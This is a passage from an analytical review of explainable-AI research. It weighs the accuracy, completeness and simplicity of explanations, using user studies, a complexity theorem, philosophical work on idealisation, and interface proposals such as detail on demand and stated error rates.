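Predictions were clearly worse at 70% than at 100%. The result at 85% was inconclusive, as the data fit anything from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 2. Predictions did not get significantly worse between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further fall of ten points or more. They suggest that understanding collapses at some threshold between 100% and 70%. But people with the 70% heat map were already close to guessing and could hardly do worse, so the experiment does not show that a 55% explanation is as good as a 70% one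 in general.

Even with fully accurate heat maps, only 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 charts correctly, and many of the others did no better than chance. The heat maps showed people where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered. Inaccurate heat maps mainly reduced the number of people who worked this out.

People were also poor judges of what they had learned. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the 55% group, compared with 59% of those with accurate heat maps. Because all four groups had a heat map, Baer and colleagues cannot tell whether the inaccurate ones misled people or were just useless to them.

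### Accuracy and completeness together

In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues varied the accuracy and completeness of explanations for a program that recommended songs. The program chose artists by finding listeners with similar taste, then chose songs with a set of 100 decision trees. The most accurate explanation showed a sample of those trees. A less accurate one showed a single tree trained to imitate them, and the least accurate showed a rule with one feature, such as loudness. The researchers made explanations more complete by adding information, such as more of the similar listeners and a diagram of the whole process.

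Researchers gave 17 people with no computer science background up to eight songs each and asked them why a program had chosen those songs. They scored each person's understanding by subtracting the number of wrong statements from the number of right ones.

| Accuracy | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores, and generally high trust |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores |
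| High | Low | Among the worst scores |
| Low | High | Second-best average score, but the three lowest trust ratings |

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the medium version was not the best compromise and the fullest one did not overwhelm people. Accurate detail without the wider picture seems to have been especially hard to use. People who saw the real decision trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others, and some focused on the trees and neglected the rest.

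Each group had only four or five people, so these differences are suggestive at best. The setting also favoured long explanations. Participants had them on paper, in sessions of up to two hours, and a researcher repeatedly asked them for reasons, whereas a driver approaching an obstacle has no time to study an explanation in this way.

Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to reduce an explanation's accuracy before its completeness if users find the full explanation too much effort. This is poor advice for the van, where keeping completeness at the expense of accuracy produces the short rule. It may be reasonable for songs, where a wrong idea of the program does little harm.

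### Accurate explanations that hide mistakes

An accurate explanation does not necessarily help people notice a system's errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model used either eight facts about a flat or only two, its floor area and number of bathrooms. Some people saw the formula and others saw only the prediction. The two versions of the model nearly always gave the same prediction for a flat, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

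The model was easiest to predict when it was shown as a formula with two facts, as the researchers had expected. But people did not follow it more closely than the hidden model with eight facts, even on ordinary flats, where following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. Seeing the formula made the error harder to notice, even though the formula showed its cause. The second experiment produced the same result with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

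In the third experiment, people priced every flat before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in a fourth experiment they warned some people that the flat was unusual. Among people who saw no warning, those who saw the formula did worse again than those who didn't. People who saw the warning corrected the price more than those who didn't, and by about the same amount whether or not they saw the formula.

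Information overload is a good explanation for this pattern, though the experiments did not measure attention directly. In the first two experiments, people may also have stuck to the high price they had just predicted the model would give. This cannot be the whole reason, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the prediction step. People shown the formula with eight facts, which gave them the most to read, made the worst price estimates in the first two experiments, although the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data.

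In these experiments, people could have an accurate explanation and still overlook details of the case in front of them. Simplifying the explanation further would not necessarily have helped, because they needed to know that the flat was unusual, and the formula did not show that.

### What a fixed length rules out

One position is that the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity is a mathematical fact. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats both the model and its explanation as functions that turn inputs into outputs. The complexity K of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. The central result concerns a model *f* and an explanation *g*:

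if K(g) < K(f), then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

An explanation *g* is simpler than a model *f* if its program is shorter than the shortest program that computes *f*. If *g* matched *f* on every input, its program would also compute *f*, which is a contradiction. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it on at least one input. A simple model, such as the braking rule, can have an explanation that is both exact and short.

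The theorem does not establish how often the explanation will be wrong. The explanation might fail on a single input that never occurs, or on most of what a user encounters, as the short rule does in the yard. Rao also states that for nearly all random yes-or-no functions, even a slightly shorter explanation must be wrong on a quarter of the inputs. This cannot be right, because a table that omits only the last few answers is slightly shorter than the full table and is wrong about those few at most.

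A better guide to the cost of accuracy is a construction that Rao gives for models whose output changes gradually. Divide the range of each input into *m* steps, and give one output for each of the resulting cells. With *d* inputs, there are:

number of cells = mᵈ

Halving the largest possible error requires doubling *m*, which multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵈ, or by 8 for three inputs and 1,024 for ten. Many models have much shorter descriptions, but this growth shows why an accurate explanation can become very long when a model has many inputs. Local explanations need fewer cells. One that covers only a tenth of the range of each of three inputs needs a thousandth as many.

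The theorem applies only to explanations in Rao's sense, which must give an output for every input. "It never brakes without an obstacle" does not do this, so the theorem does not apply to it. For a complicated model, the theorem rules out explanations that are short, complete and accurate all at once, but it allows short, accurate explanations that are incomplete.

This also limits the paper's further conclusion that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. That conclusion would apply to a law that required a simple copy of the whole model. The European ruling on credit scores requires an explanation of how a person's data led to one result, which is much less demanding.

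### Searching for the shortest accurate description

A short description may be enough for one model but not for another, so software can try several lengths. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler did this for formulas fitted to data in *Evolving Explanations* (2026). One language model described a formula in words, starting with a single sentence about the overall trend. Another tried to reconstruct the formula from the description alone. The software then compared the two formulas on 200 inputs. If the largest difference exceeded a small tolerance, the first language model wrote a more detailed description, up to a fifth level that explained every term.

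The process found an accurate description in 84% of 250 runs, mostly at the second level, which asks only for the terms and the direction of their effects. This doesn't establish that such brief descriptions are enough, because directions alone don't give the size of a coefficient. Since the second model closely recovered formulas with several coefficients, their descriptions must have included numbers that the instructions for that level did not ask for.

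The formulas were small, with 3 to 17 parts, and the success rate fell to 62% on one dataset. Mayrhuber and colleagues did not test the descriptions on people. The method finds the shortest description from which a language model can recover the formula, and that description may be too long or too dense for the intended reader.

The test is useful in one respect, because it measures whether the words match the formula regardless of how good the formula is. On one dataset, the formulas explained as little as 12% of the variation, but 90% of the runs ended with an accurate description of the formula.

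### When a false statement can explain

Some philosophers question whether accuracy should have priority, since scientists often use false statements to explain things. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Its derivation falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions hardly affect the result, so the assumption helps people see what matters. Philosophers call such an intentional distortion an idealisation.

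London's Tube map leaves out streets and straightens tunnels that bend. Passengers can still rely on it to plan a journey, as long as they don't use it to judge how far apart two stations are.

Idealisation can also go wrong. In 2021, a Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. It attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the shortcut.

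The gas law and the nitrogen model both contain falsehoods, so Sullivan needs another way to tell them apart. The paper adopts an existing theory that an idealisation may distort only factors that make no difference to what it explains. By this standard, the short braking rule is acceptable on a motorway. If the speed is always high, the car brakes exactly when it detects an obstacle, and the other conditions make no difference. In the yard, those conditions do affect when the car brakes, so the rule is a bad explanation there.

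Sullivan applied the standard to current methods and found that leading kinds of attribution and counterfactual explanation often failed it. The argument therefore supports the claim that simplified explanations can be good more than the claim that current ones are.

There is also a dispute about what the false part contributes. One view is that the gas law gives understanding because of what it gets right, such as the relation between pressure and volume, and that the false assumption only makes it easier to use. The answer matters little to interface designers, because on either view the user has to know where the simplification stops working. Physicists know the limits of the gas law, but a driver who reads "it brakes when it detects an obstacle" has no way of knowing that the rule fails at low speed on a dry road.

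### Who chooses the simplification

Critics of simplified explanations worry about persuasion. Sullivan lists several of their charges, including "fairwashing" (making an unfair model look fair) and leading users to trust models more than they should.

An explanation can favour whoever writes it even when every word is true, because the writer chooses what to leave out. Suppose a car brakes hard on a wet road at high speed and a passenger is hurt. "It braked for an obstacle because you were driving fast" and "It braked for an obstacle because the road was wet" are equally short, and each names conditions that were enough to make the car brake. A manufacturer facing a complaint would probably prefer the first because it blames the driver. Both explanations would pass a test that only checks whether the named conditions held.

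The choice of which causes to include in a simplified explanation should not be left entirely to a party that benefits from that choice. Simplification is not dishonest in itself, and a long explanation can also hide an awkward fact. It would help to publish a fixed rule for selecting causes in advance, and to keep a record that lets someone else see what the short version left out.

### Detail on demand

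The most common proposal for avoiding the trade-off is to show a short explanation first and let users ask for more. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) developed this idea from two studies of a program that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. Another also coloured each word by its effect on the rating.

In the first study, 74 people saw an animation of both versions and expected the coloured words to make the program more accurate. After using both, they split evenly on which they preferred. Thirteen complained that the colours were distracting, although mental workload, measured by a standard questionnaire, did not differ between the versions.

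Some people preferred the gauge because they misunderstood it. About a quarter of those who chose it believed it took the context of their writing into account. Both versions used the same model, which added up the effects of individual words. The gauge didn't show the model's mistakes, such as treating "isolated" as unimportant in a text about an unhappy experience, so people could imagine a more capable program.

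In the second study, the researchers interviewed 12 students. Half saw the colours while they typed, and the other half saw them only after finishing and pressing a button marked "How was this rating calculated?" Several people wanted to see only the few most important words. Others were puzzled that the gauge was negative when most of the words were green, though some of them later realised that one strong word could outweigh several mild ones.

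Springer and Whittaker conclude that interfaces should begin with simplified feedback, which may hide errors, and reveal more on request. Beginning this way is risky. Their participants overrated the program because the simplified feedback hid its errors, and users who never ask for more will keep that false impression. With the car, it would be safer to begin with a statement that is incomplete but true.

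There is little evidence for detail on demand, though people often recommend it. The interviews did not establish that people who chose to open the details understood the program better. Kulesza and colleagues suggest putting abstract information behind concrete examples, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's formula until the user asks for it, but neither group tested the idea. Detail on demand should reduce clutter and requires little effort from users, but we don't yet know whether it improves their understanding.

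### Separate views from one record

The driver can get the short rule and the engineer the full rule. Similarly, SmartEx gives employees and visitors different explanations, and EASA asks for detail that suits the user and the task.

In *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (2024), Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues describe how an organisation could produce explanations systematically. A "legal engineer" works out from laws and company policies who needs which explanation. Engineers then link each requirement to entries in an audit trail, and software generates the text from those entries. The paper classifies explanations along nine dimensions, including timing, form and content. The researchers tested the approach on loan applications and the allocation of school places, in small pilots with partners in finance and education.

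As with refused credit, the shared record lets an auditor check that the short and full accounts describe the same decision.

Researchers disagree about whether generative AI should word the explanations. Tsakalakis and colleagues avoid it because they consider it too imprecise for explanations that have legal weight. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes an agent built on a language model that would rewrite technical results for business experts, data analysts or data scientists. The paper's bank of 112 questions shows how varied the requests can be, but such an agent could also add details that are not in the record.

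The pilots and SmartEx are reasonable evidence that separate views are feasible, but not that each group understands its own view. Even with separate views, each reader still faces the trade-off. The driver, for example, gets a short explanation and needs it to be true.

### Stating what is missing

A short explanation could include a note that it is incomplete, for example "Obstacle ahead (speed and road conditions also count)". Readers may need this note more than designers expect. *How people detect incomplete explanations* proposes that people regard an explanation as complete when they can form a single picture of how the cause led to the effect, and notice a gap only when they have to consider several possibilities. If this theory is right, "the car braked because of an obstacle" will seem complete, because it is easy to picture and contains no hint of the other conditions.

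A general list of the features a program can use may not be enough to prevent wrong assumptions. Everyone in the song experiment had a complete list, yet every participant assumed at some point that the program used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One person read the list several times and then asked about lyrics. Telling participants directly that the program ignores lyrics might have worked better, but the researchers did not try this.

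The warning about the unusual flats is the strongest evidence that a short, specific note helps. But the warning was about the case rather than a gap in the explanation, and it included an explicit instruction to take the unusual layout into account. The researchers also knew which flats to mark, while a real system would have to detect unusual cases itself and would miss some.

### Showing the explanation's own error rate

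An interface could also show how often its explanation doesn't match the system's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested something similar for LIME, and it could help readers judge accuracy. In the song experiment, people rated the accuracy and completeness of their explanations almost identically, even when the researchers had made one high and the other low.

Software can calculate such a rate whenever it can run both the explanation and the system. The work on formulas shows that this is sometimes possible even for an explanation in words. But an average over all eight cases would badly understate how often the short braking rule fails in the yard, so the interface would have to calculate the rate for the conditions in which the person drives.

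Even the right rate does not tell drivers when to expect an error. To do that, the interface would have to add "except at low speed on a dry road", and the short rule with this exception is equivalent to the full rule. The exception is worth adding when there are only three conditions, but the list of exceptions for a large model could be longer than anyone would read.

A developer could instead have the interface check the short explanation against the system each time before showing it. If the explanation matches the system's behaviour in the current case and under small changes to it, the interface can show the short version. If it doesn't match, as would happen whenever the van creeps towards an obstacle in the dry yard, the interface can show the longer one, so that drivers see the extra conditions when they matter. This would catch false explanations more reliably than an average error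 rate, but none of these experiments tested whether people understand a system better when its explanations change length from case to case, or whether they notice error rates at all.
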